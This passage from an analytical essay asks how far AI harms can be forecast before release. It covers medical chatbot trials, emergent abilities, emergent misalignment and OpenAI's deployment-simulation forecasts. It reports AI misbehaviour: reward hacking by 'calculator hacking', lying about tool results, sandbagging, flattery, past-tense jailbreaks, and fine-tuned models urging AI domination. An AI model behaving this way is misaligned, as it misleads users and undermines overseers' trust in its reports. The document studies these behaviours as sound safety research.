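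The company was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in the result. Its co-founder and chief medical officer, Bhimani (2025), writes in *Real World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)* that the method allows more than 95% of patient calls to run on "auto-pilot". The final severe harm rate of 0.00% is also less reassuring than it looks, because a rate just under 0.005% would round to the same figure, and 1.85 million calls at that rate would include about 90 with a severe problem.

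Even taken at face value, the study does not show that harms first appear in use. Clinicians found most of the errors in test calls, and the company corrected many of them. But the company also drew on its experience with patients when it built the last version. *Perfecting Human–AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) makes a stronger claim for live calls, reporting that more than 115 million interactions with patients revealed failures that curated data had missed. In live conversation, the sound may be poor, patients may only hint at what they want, and some switch language halfway through. Now that developers know about these conditions, they can recreate many of them in tests.

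A randomised experiment with 1,298 UK adults provides better evidence that the setting matters. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave participants medical scenarios written by doctors, such as one in which a student develops a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, usually an internet search or their own knowledge.

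When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. In conversation with participants, they mentioned one in about 69% of cases, and participants included one in their final answers in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the participants who used the models.

In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the participant's opening message left out details the model needed. Participants also ignored correct suggestions, which were hard to pick out because only about a third of the conditions the models mentioned were right. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one got advice from the model to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

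Exam questions on the same medical topics did not predict these failures, and patients simulated by language models did not predict them well. The simulated patients got better results than the human participants and varied less. The three models are now old, and the participants were acting out an illness, so the gap may be different for current models and real patients. But Bean and colleagues gave the same models the same cases with and without a person in between, which isolates the effect of the user. They also found the problem without releasing anything to patients, and recommend this kind of trial before any public release in healthcare. Developers can reproduce at least part of the setting in a test if they are willing to recruit participants.

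Narayanan and Kapoor's title is too strong as a general rule. The warm models made more errors than the originals on identical questions, so the difference came from the model. A sexual image of a child is harmful wherever a model produces it. A model that cannot write a working attack program is safe in that respect in every setting. The evidence fits a more moderate claim, that the model limits what harm is possible and the setting determines how much of it occurs.

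### The comparison with electricity and computers

A sceptic can reasonably ask why open-ended use should be a special problem for AI. People built power stations and sold computers without first listing everything electricity and computers would be used for. Both technologies caused accidents, and society learned to live with them.

Electricity is a more encouraging precedent. It has many uses, but most of the direct injuries come from shock or fire. In 1894 American insurers, who paid for fire damage, funded the testing laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, and a national wiring code followed in 1897. An electrician can fit a fuse without knowing what the wire will power, because the fuse cuts off excessive current in any case.

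Computers are a closer match, since one machine can run any program, and some of their worst harms first appeared in use. Between 1985 and 1987 the Therac-25, a software-controlled radiotherapy machine, gave massive overdoses to six patients. In November 1988 a graduate student named Robert Morris released a program that spread to thousands of computers on the early internet and slowed many to a standstill. The American government responded by funding a team at Carnegie Mellon University to collect reports of such incidents and coordinate efforts to deal with them. This history suggests that societies can cope with harms that first appear in use if they build institutions to notice and correct them.

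General-purpose AI differs from both technologies in two ways that make coping harder. First, a conventional computer does nothing until someone writes a program for a task, which requires thinking about that task in some detail, whereas a language model will attempt tasks that nobody has analysed. Second, people have taken up AI faster than they took up the personal computer, according to Bengio and colleagues. Electricity spread slowly enough that engineers and insurers had decades to learn from accidents. The economic historian Paul David calculated in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, 17 years after Thomas Edison opened his New York power station.

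In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people may try a chatbot quickly, but organisations are slow to rely on AI where errors are dangerous. That would leave time to learn about the risks in the settings that matter most. The argument probably holds for aircraft and nuclear power stations, where regulators must approve changes. It is less convincing for police work, where an officer can paste a witness statement into a chatbot without anyone's approval.

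### Shared routes to harm and limits on permissions

Another objection is that safety may not require a list of uses if severe harm can happen in only a few ways. Someone who gets a model's help to design a biological weapon still needs materials, and a supplier can check its customers without knowing what they asked a chatbot. Bengio and colleagues include controls on such materials among the defences outside the model. Similarly, a bank can delay a suspicious transfer whether the fraudster used a cloned voice, a forged invoice or a fake romance.

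This objection holds for harms that depend on a step that someone can control. Many of the harms in the warmth and medical studies involve no such step, because the person reads the answer and acts on it. Slow harms don't involve one either. Relins and Birks point out that if every officer in a force uses AI for routine reports, each report may seem trivial, but the combined effect on what the force knows and decides could be profound. A list of routes is also based on the harms people already know about. The machine-written stories that overwhelmed magazines arrived through the ordinary submissions page, which nobody had thought of as a route to harm.

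A company can also limit what a system is allowed to do, which requires even less foresight. An AI agent whose payment card has a £200 limit cannot spend more than that on the card, whatever the task and whatever goes wrong. A company running 1,000 such agents can therefore lose at most £200,000 through their cards. A developer can also limit access to the model by releasing it to a small group first or offering it only through an online service, which leaves more ways to respond if unexpected harm occurs. Bengio and colleagues state that measures like these can reduce some risks that nobody expected.

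Such limits are the best answer to the argument where they apply, because they hold for uses that nobody imagined. But whoever sets them still has to anticipate kinds of action, if not particular uses. An administrator who worries about deleted records may give an agent permission to read a database but not to change it. The agent can still disclose what it reads, which the administrator has to consider separately. Limits also reduce usefulness. An agent that cannot send email cannot take over someone's correspondence, so customers will want to grant it more permissions. Finally, limits require someone who can enforce them. A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer restrict who uses the model or what they connect it to.

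None of these limits controls what people do with a model's advice. The chatbots in the experiment by Bean and colleagues could not take actions, yet the participants who relied on them did worse than the control group at naming a relevant condition.

### Assessing each deployment as a narrow product

The remaining objection is that few organisations need a system that does everything. A clinic may want one only to remind patients of appointments and answer questions about their medicines. The clinic could define that purpose, list the hazards and measure the errors, as the maker of a tumour classifier does, and ignore everything else the underlying model can do. The Hippocratic AI study suggests this can work. The job was limited, clinicians could judge whether the advice was right, and the error rate fell from one version to the next.

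It also took a great deal of work, with the 6,234 clinicians making an average of 49 calls each for one product in one field. Few of the organisations that now build a tool by writing a prompt would have the resources to do anything similar. Relins and Birks add that these organisations would find little existing research to draw on. A buyer can learn something about one facial recognition system from studies of another, because both do the same task. But findings about a language model that summarises witness statements may not hold when the same model sorts emergency calls.

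Stating a narrow purpose for a system also does not keep its use narrow. At the academic medical centre, more than a third of the interactions had nothing to do with healthcare. Relins and Birks therefore want the rules for general-purpose AI to apply to any system that contains such a model. This would include systems where the model performs only one step in a longer process, such as pulling names and dates out of a report, because its mistakes carry over into later steps. They also want agencies to choose a purpose-built tool instead where one could do the job.

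This rule is stricter than the evidence requires. A developer can fix the model's instructions, restrict its inputs and reject any output that is not a name or a date. Testers can then count errors much as they would for a narrow tool, even if they cannot explain what happens inside the model. The rule makes more sense for a system that accepts and produces free text, since such a system restricts the model very little.

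Organisations that cannot test a deployment thoroughly often plan to have a person check each output instead. Relins and Birks regard this as incoherent for much of the work given to general-purpose AI. An officer can weigh a narrow tool's risk score against facts the tool lacked, but can find an omission in a model's summary of a long case file only by reading the file, which is the work the model was supposed to save.

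The dilemma is overstated, because checking often takes less time than doing the work. An officer needs only a few minutes to compare the dates in a summary with the pages it cites, and can read a random tenth of the files in full to estimate how often the summaries fail. Neither check will reliably catch a rare but serious omission in a file that nobody reads in full.

Any assessment of a deployment also stops being valid when the model changes. Relins and Birks conclude that approval of one version should not carry over to later versions, and they want a regulator that can demand new tests. A clinic that rents a model through an online service may not control when the supplier replaces it. Unless the contract fixes the version or requires notice of changes, the clinic may not learn of the replacement until patients report a difference.

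## Abilities and tendencies that training produces unplanned

When a supplier replaces a model, the new one may have abilities and habits that even the supplier did not plan. Nobody specifies the abilities that training produces, but they may still be predictable. The evidence differs for capabilities (what a model can do when made to try) and dispositions (what it tends to do unprompted).

### How a smooth average can hide a sudden skill

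A language model's loss is its average error over all the tokens (words or parts of words) it has to predict, so a change in one rare skill barely affects it. If one token in 100,000 is the answer to an arithmetic problem, and a larger model's error on those tokens is 2 units lower, that improvement reduces the loss by only 0.00002 units.

Ganguli and colleagues gave three-digit addition as a real case. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) repeats their figures: a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. The loss fell steadily as the models got larger, so even an exact forecast of it would not have let anyone predict when they would learn to add. Two models with nearly the same loss can also differ substantially on particular tasks, according to research cited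 in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026).

### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Performance stays close to random guessing up to some scale, then rises well above chance.

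Experts can easily misread the flat part of a graph of performance against scale, as happened with Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. When GPT-3 did no better than chance after seeing a single worked example, its makers suspected the model's design or training objective and suggested building a different kind of model of similar size. Google later trained PaLM without those major changes but with about eight times as much computing power, and it beat chance.

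A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. A sum with a five-digit answer typically counts as right only if every digit is right. If a model gets each of *L* tokens right with probability *p*, and the errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*<sup>*L*</sup>. The same arithmetic applies to any task with several steps that must all succeed. With 10 steps:

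| Chance that each step succeeds | Chance that all 10 succeed |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |

If a task has ten independent steps and a model must get all of them right, raising its chance of success on each step from 0.50 to 0.80 still leaves it failing nearly nine tasks in ten. At 0.95 per step, it completes more than half. Someone who looked only at finished tasks would see a sudden new ability, although the model had improved gradually at each step.

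Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3 models doing multiplication and addition. When they counted the wrong tokens in each answer instead of marking the whole answer right or wrong, performance improved smoothly with size. When they kept the strict marking but added many more test questions, even the small models did slightly better than chance. They also found that over 92% of the claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, relied on one of two all-or-nothing measures. In image-recognition networks, they produced similar jumps by giving credit only when a network classified a whole set of images correctly.

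In an article by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Schaeffer said that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper is more careful, stating that language models may still have emergent abilities and that only some of the claimed ones appear to be artefacts.

The later evidence supports the careful version of the claim. Wei and colleagues had already found that scores on a few tasks, such as translation from French to English, jump even when answers get partial credit. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment in which Du and colleagues trained models of three sizes and scored them on the probability they gave to the right answer. Even with this scoring, performance stayed near chance until the loss fell below a certain level, then rose abruptly. However, Sun and Wang found no sharp transition on any of six harder benchmarks among 4,569 models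 from a public leaderboard. Their result does not contradict Du's, because pooling so many different models could hide a jump that occurs at a different size in each family.

Zhao and colleagues, whose work the same survey describes, offer an explanation that fits much of both sides' evidence. They trained small models on artificial tasks such as counting, with 200 to 250 models at each size differing only in the random numbers that start the training. Near the size at which the ability appeared, the models fell into two groups, one that had learned the task and one that had not, and the share that had learned it rose smoothly with size. If large models behave the same way, and a company can afford only one training run, whether it sees a jump will depend partly on luck.

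### Why a smooth cause does not date the danger

Partial credit is a sensible way to study how a model learns, but much harm depends on the model getting the whole result right. A program written to break into a network, for example, either works or does not. Berti and colleagues make a similar point about arithmetic. If the right answer is 9724 and a model gives 2724, only one digit is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000.

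Even if success at each step of a task improves smoothly, a forecaster can predict when a dangerous ability will appear only by also knowing the number of steps and the success rate at each one. Small errors in either matter a great deal. Suppose a forecaster expects the next model to succeed at 90% of steps and it succeeds at 95%. For a task of 10 steps, the predicted chance of completing the task is 35% and the actual chance is 60%. If the task actually takes 20 steps, the same two rates give 12% and 36%. Real steps are also not independent, as Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo acknowledge for tokens. An agent may notice a mistake and go back, or make an early mistake that spoils everything after it.

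Tests can also miss an ability in its early stages, when the model rarely succeeds. A model that completes a task once in 1,000 attempts will probably fail every item in a test of 200, since the chance of no successes is 0.999<sup>200</sup>, or 82%. Yet an attacker who can try 1,000 times, and who loses nothing by failing, has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The success rate at which an ability becomes dangerous therefore depends partly on how much an attacker loses when an attempt fails.

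The scale at which an ability appears also changes as training methods improve. Wei and colleagues report that, at first, training on written instructions seemed to help only models with 68 billion parameters or more. Other researchers soon obtained similar behaviour from a model with 11 billion, and OpenAI then trained a model with 1.3 billion that human raters judged better than much larger ones. Bengio and colleagues report that by 2026, capability gains came increasingly from techniques that developers apply after the initial training. A forecast based on the size of the initial training run misses those gains.

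### Forecasting scores on particular tasks

Researchers have since tried to predict task scores directly, and have found that replacing strict marking with partial credit is not enough. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced the difficulty in multiple-choice tests to the probabilities that models assign to wrong answers. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 0.20 to 0.30, and that of one wrong answer from 0.15 to 0.35. It now gets the question wrong, even though the probability of the right answer, which is the quantity that scaling laws describe, has improved.

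A study of five families of models measured how closely their results on individual questions tracked computing power. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the probability of the right answer was closely correlated with computing power for about 90% of the questions. When the right answer was scored against the other options, the correlation was close for only about 40%. Using the Brier score, a continuous measure that a 2023 paper had recommended, made almost no difference. A forecaster would also have to predict how the probability the model assigns to each wrong answer changes.

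How often forecasts work depends heavily on the tasks and the set-up. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed 46 tasks from an earlier study and found a smooth, predictable relation between loss and performance in 18 of them, or 39%. On the rest, performance sometimes fell as models got larger, rose and then fell, jumped, or showed no trend. On one test of common sense, performance followed a clean trend in one research group's experiments but rose and fell in another's. The two groups had used some of the same training data but differed in details such as the number of answer choices.

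Researchers at Apple got better results by keeping the training recipe fixed. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 experiments and fitted a simple formula to 12 benchmarks:

−log *Q* = *A* / *C*<sup>*α*</sup>

Here *Q* is the share of correct answers, adjusted for guessing, *C* is the computing power used in training, and *A* and *α* are constants for each benchmark. If each tenfold increase in computing power halves the right-hand side, a score of 0.2% rises to about 4%, 20%, 45% and 67% over the next four increases. A smooth law can therefore produce a score that looks flat, climbs quickly and then levels off.

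Krajewski and colleagues used the formula to predict the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computing power as the models they had fitted it to. The predictions were off by 2 percentage points on average and by 5.6 points in the worst case, school mathematics. This is good evidence that a developer can forecast the next model's score once the ability has begun to show. But they excluded every model that scored within 5 points of chance from the fit, because those scores were too erratic. This rule would exclude the first two scores in the invented example. The formula is therefore least useful while a model still fails at nearly everything, which is when a safety team would most want a forecast.

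A more flexible method lets a neural network learn the shape of the curve from the histories of many earlier models. According to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), such a network predicted accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard curve, and it also worked for families of models it had not been trained on. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) examines the highest score that post-trained models reach for a given amount of computing power. This is more relevant to safety than an average score, which can mislead because people who want to misuse a model can choose the best one available.

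All these methods extrapolate from scores on existing tests. They can help estimate when an ability will appear, but they cannot reveal abilities that nobody has thought to measure.

### Overall progress and single benchmarks

Progress measured across many benchmarks together has been steadier than progress on any single one. The best score on the Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many tests, rose from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives a similar rate of 15 points a year for the period after April 2024.

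Even this trend changed once. Epoch found that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, so the earlier pace was about 8 points a year. Extending that pace from GPT-4's score of 126 in March 2023 would have given a forecast of about 153 for September 2026, which is 14 points too low, or nearly a year's progress at the new pace.

Scores on a single benchmark can rise much faster. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar puzzle games that come with no instructions, and people can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported that the best score among leading models was 0.5% when ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026. On the test set-up that the foundation treats as comparable between models, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. With a set-up that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working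 memory, Astra scored 99.9% on the same day. The software around a model can therefore affect a score as much as several months of progress, and a forecast based on the model alone leaves out that effect.

Nothing in the overall index suggested a jump this large on one test, and a starting score of 0.5% left forecasters little to extrapolate from. Experts' forecasts have also tended to be too low. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists and people with a record of accurate forecasts, concludes from recent benchmark results that its median expert substantially underestimates progress. This is a reason to expect abilities to arrive earlier than the typical expert predicts. It does not show that experts are equally wrong about effects on society, because benchmarks may exaggerate how useful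 a model is in ordinary work.

### Emergent misalignment

Dispositions are harder to forecast, because there may be no trend to extend. The clearest case is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Jan Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025 after fine-tuning GPT-4o (training the finished model further) on examples in which an assistant supplied code with security holes and did not mention them. When they asked the model questions unrelated to programming, some of its answers gave malicious advice or asserted that AI should enslave humans.

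The insecure code alone did not cause the broad misbehaviour. What the model learned also depended on the apparent purpose of the examples. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that the misbehaviour largely disappeared when researchers presented the same code as material for a computer security course.

Later researchers produced the effect with other kinds of bad advice. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports on three models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports examples. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, gave misaligned answers at a rate that rose from zero after training on risky financial data.

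| Fine-tuning data | Questions | Misaligned answers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 8 that the researchers selected | 20% | *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* |
| Insecure code | 48 that they had fixed in advance | 6% | *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* |
| Medical | 168 on other subjects | 26.8% | *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* |
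| Financial | The same 168 | 34.5% | *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* |
| Sports | The same 168 | 27.3% | *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* |
| Financial, Llama-3.3-70B | A separate test | 40.7% | *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* |

These rates are not comparable because they depend on the questions and the scoring. The first two come from the same research and differ by a factor of three because the questions were different. To score answers, researchers commonly have another language model rate each one from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) gives the usual rule, which counts an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

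The misalignment rate is another all-or-nothing measure, because it counts the answers that score below a threshold for alignment. If a model's scores slip from 35 to 25, the rate can go from zero to 100%, although the answers have changed only slightly. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites research in which the rate for identical answers changed substantially with the judge or the threshold. It adds that a single rate does not show how a model is misaligned, and proposes measuring eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, with a harmless training set for comparison.

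Some of the effect may also come from incidental features of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to correct a misaligned model almost immediately, but this recovery depended largely on the length of the responses in the training data. After the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. The researchers could still induce the misalignment, so their results cast more doubt on claims about how lasting or reversible it is than on its existence.

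### Whether anyone expected it

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment by accident, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026). Turner, Soligo and colleagues report in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that experts surveyed before the result was published found it highly unexpected. None of the 21 risks that Weidinger and colleagues listed in 2021 describes it.

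The effect was a surprise, but that does not make it inherently unforeseeable. Anyone able to fine-tune a model could have run the experiment by training a model on one subject and asking it about others. They had no reason to try it. Researchers found the effect in a laboratory, using data they had deliberately made harmful, so it is weak evidence of how often ordinary products behave this way. OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter users, is better evidence that an unplanned tendency can reach the public.

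Researchers still disagree about why the effects of such narrow training spread so widely. The leading explanation is that a model learns many kinds of character from its pre-training text, and that training on bad examples strengthens the villainous ones. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, identifies a pattern of internal activity, corresponding to a "toxic persona", that researchers can strengthen or weaken to increase or reduce misbehaviour. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, did the same in four openly available models and raised the rate of misbehaviour in well-behaved models to as much as 62%. They then searched a million web documents for text that activated the same patterns, and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agents.

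On a rival account, misalignment spreads because the adjustments that help a model write insecure code also happen to affect unrelated behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* describes a test of the two accounts on one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Removing the persona-related part of the model's internal activity throughout fine-tuning cut the misalignment rate from 27.7% to zero. Adding that part to a model without the bad training raised the rate to 45.4%. Removing it only from training's changes to the model's parameters left the rate at 26.6%. These results favour the persona account, though only for this model.

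*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) suggests that harmful training also damages a model's ability to keep characters apart. After such training, models from four families gave more extreme answers when playing a character and were less consistent when asked the same question again. This finding is compatible with the persona account, because a model could both lean towards a villain and become worse at playing other characters.

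Explanations like these have begun to make the effect partly predictable. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal response to a question before the narrow training could help predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. In OpenAI's experiments, the toxic persona pattern sometimes revealed that a training procedure was causing misalignment before the model's answers did. Developers can now check for this tendency during training, which nobody knew to do before 2025.

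### Kind, rate and date

People can often predict what kind of ability training will produce, but when it will appear is harder to predict. In 2021, for example, Weidinger and colleagues listed help with writing code for cyberattacks as an anticipated risk. Forecasts of a model's performance are fairly good once its scores have risen clearly above chance, provided the training recipe stays the same. They are poor while scores are close to zero, and changes in training methods or surrounding software can make them outdated. A company that waits for a forecast date before it prepares safeguards may therefore be too late. It can reduce that risk by testing often and acting when a model reaches a level well below the one it considers dangerous.

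Even the kind of tendency that training will produce can be hard to anticipate. Emergent misalignment surprised specialists, and a later training run may produce another tendency that nobody has yet written a question to test for. Once researchers know what kind of tendency to look for, they can test for it with little effort, but the rate they measure depends heavily on the questions they ask. Betley and colleagues measured rates of 6% and 20% with different sets of questions. To estimate how often users would encounter the behaviour, a developer would need questions that resemble real conversations.

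## What tests before release can and cannot show

The evaluation gap is the difference between a model's behaviour in tests and in real use. Bengio and colleagues attribute it to three limits of testing: some tests measure the wrong thing, good scores do not reliably predict behaviour in real use, and nobody can design a test for a failure they have not thought of.

A test can make a model look more or less capable than it is. In a multiple-choice test, a model may find the right answer through a shortcut, so its score overstates its skill. In experiments, models have also scored below their ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Some dangerous abilities are hard to measure directly because a realistic test would have the model do something dangerous, such as part of developing a weapon.

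A test can also measure a skill accurately and still be a poor guide to how well a system works in practice. In the British medical experiment, for example, the chatbots did much better alone than when people consulted them. More realistic tests can narrow this part of the gap between test results and performance in practice.

Failures that nobody thought of are harder to deal with, and they occur even within familiar risks. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but researchers got around this training just by putting the requests in the past tense. Red teams may find such tricks, but Bengio and colleagues warn that a red team's failure to find a problem does not show that the risk is low. A team's findings depend on its members, its instructions, how many rounds of attack it tries and whether the model has access to tools.

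### How much a clean test rules out

Even a well-designed test covers a limited number of cases. Suppose a model fails in a share *p* of conversations, and a tester tries *n* conversations that are independent of one another. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find an upper limit on the failure rate with 95% confidence, the tester looks for the rate at which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

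(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 100,000 conversations without a failure, a tester can rule out failure rates above about 3 in 100,000. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the test cannot show that. If people have 1.2 billion conversations with the model, a rate of 3 in 100,000 would mean 36,000 failures. To rule out more than one expected failure, the tester would need 3.6 billion conversations without a failure, three times as many as the model will have in use.

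The expected number of failures is the failure rate multiplied by the number of queries. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) points out that two models with similar benchmark scores can therefore differ tenfold in how many failures they produce over many queries. It also found that the comparison between models depended on what counted as a failure.

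The 3/*n* limit depends on assumptions that a real test may not meet. A tester who asks a model 1,000 questions 100 times each has 100,000 answers but has tried only 1,000 questions. If the wording of the question determines whether the model fails, the test can only rule out failures on more than about 3 in 1,000 questions. The limit also assumes that the grader recognises every failure. If the grader misses half of them at random, the limit doubles to 6/*n*.

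The most demanding assumption is that test conversations resemble real ones. Suppose that 2% of real conversations go on for weeks, that the model fails in 1 in 1,000 of these, and that it never fails in short ones. Then 1.2 billion real conversations would include 24,000 failures. A tester who tried a million short conversations would see no failures and would calculate an upper limit of 3,600 failures in real use. Testing more short conversations would lower the calculated limit without making it more accurate.

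### Replaying real conversations

One way to make a test resemble use is to build it from conversations that people have already had. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this:

1. Researchers draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
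2. The new model writes the next answer.
3. An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that the researchers have not seen before.
4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list and fix the instructions for grading each one. Another model then grades the answers, and the share that it marks as misbehaviour is the forecast for that category.
5. After the release, the researchers apply the same instructions to real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

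The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, including some 700,000 with GPT-5.4. The researchers removed identifying information and used only conversations from people who had let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business customers, requests from other companies' software, and conversations with attached files, so the results may not hold for those uses.

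They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as hate or encouragement of emotional dependence, and the other nine mostly concerned deceptive or otherwise misaligned behaviour, such as inventing a tool's results. The grader was a language model, and its errors can distort the measured rates of rare behaviours. If it wrongly flagged 1 answer in 10,000, it would add 10 cases per 100,000, which is more than the total measured rate in several categories.

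Only the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were blind, meaning the researchers fixed them before seeing the outcomes. They registered an initial set on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release they improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use this second set, which was blind but not finished before release. The researchers ran the simulations for the earlier models long after those models had been released.

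### How accurate the forecasts were

The researchers compared the simulation with Challenging Prompts, a test that OpenAI already used in its release decisions. It consists of real prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. When the actual rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for Challenging Prompts.

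These percentages come from only 13 cases, pooled over three releases. The simulation predicted 12 correctly, and Challenging Prompts, the older test, predicted 7. Only four of the cases come from the blind GPT-5.4 forecasts. The simulation got all four right and Challenging Prompts got two. Three of Challenging Prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where it found no unsafe answers from any model and so predicted no change each time.

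A developer also cannot know before release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5. The simulation was right in 20 of all 27 comparisons, including those with small changes, and Challenging Prompts was right in 16. This gap is much narrower than the gap for large changes, but large changes matter more for a release decision.

The simulation also predicted how often each misbehaviour would occur. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median error across all forecasts was a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7 in 100,000. That is useful accuracy for behaviours this rare, but a simpler method, which assumes that each misbehaviour will be as common in the new model as in the last one, did about as well.

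For GPT-5.4, the simulation gave a closer estimate than this assumption in 11 of the 20 categories. But when Williams and colleagues scored the two methods by how improbable the actual counts would be under each forecast, the simulation did no better on average (*p* = 0.66). The simulation was closer in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9.

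The table gives a selection of the GPT-5.4 results, in cases per 100,000 answers.

| Category | Rate in GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate in GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
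| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Lying about tools became three times as common, and the simulation predicted this almost exactly. That forecast would have been very useful to a developer. But the last three forecasts predicted a fall, and the rates rose. Encouragement of emotional reliance, which people had warned about long before the chatbot lawsuits, became about two and a half times as common.

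The simulation did better against the older test's estimates, coming closer in 6 of 9 categories (*p* = 0.047). The researchers do not treat this result as confirmation, because they had already seen the outcomes when they found and corrected an error that had made the older test look worse than it was. They also corrected a typo in GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts; the typo had made their own method look better.

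Outsiders can use the same approach with public data, though less accurately. WildChat contains conversations from 2023 and 2024 between ChatGPT and people who received free access to it and agreed to the release of their transcripts. Forecasts from 100,000 of these conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons. An independent tester could therefore roughly check a developer's claims without access to its users' conversations.

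### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking, in which a model does arithmetic in the browser while appearing to search, first appeared in GPT-5.1. OpenAI classifies it as reward hacking, in which training rewards behaviour the developers did not want. It seldom does much damage, but it misleads users about where an answer came from.

The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. Anyone relying on the forecast would have expected the behaviour to almost disappear, but it became three times as common as in GPT-5.2.

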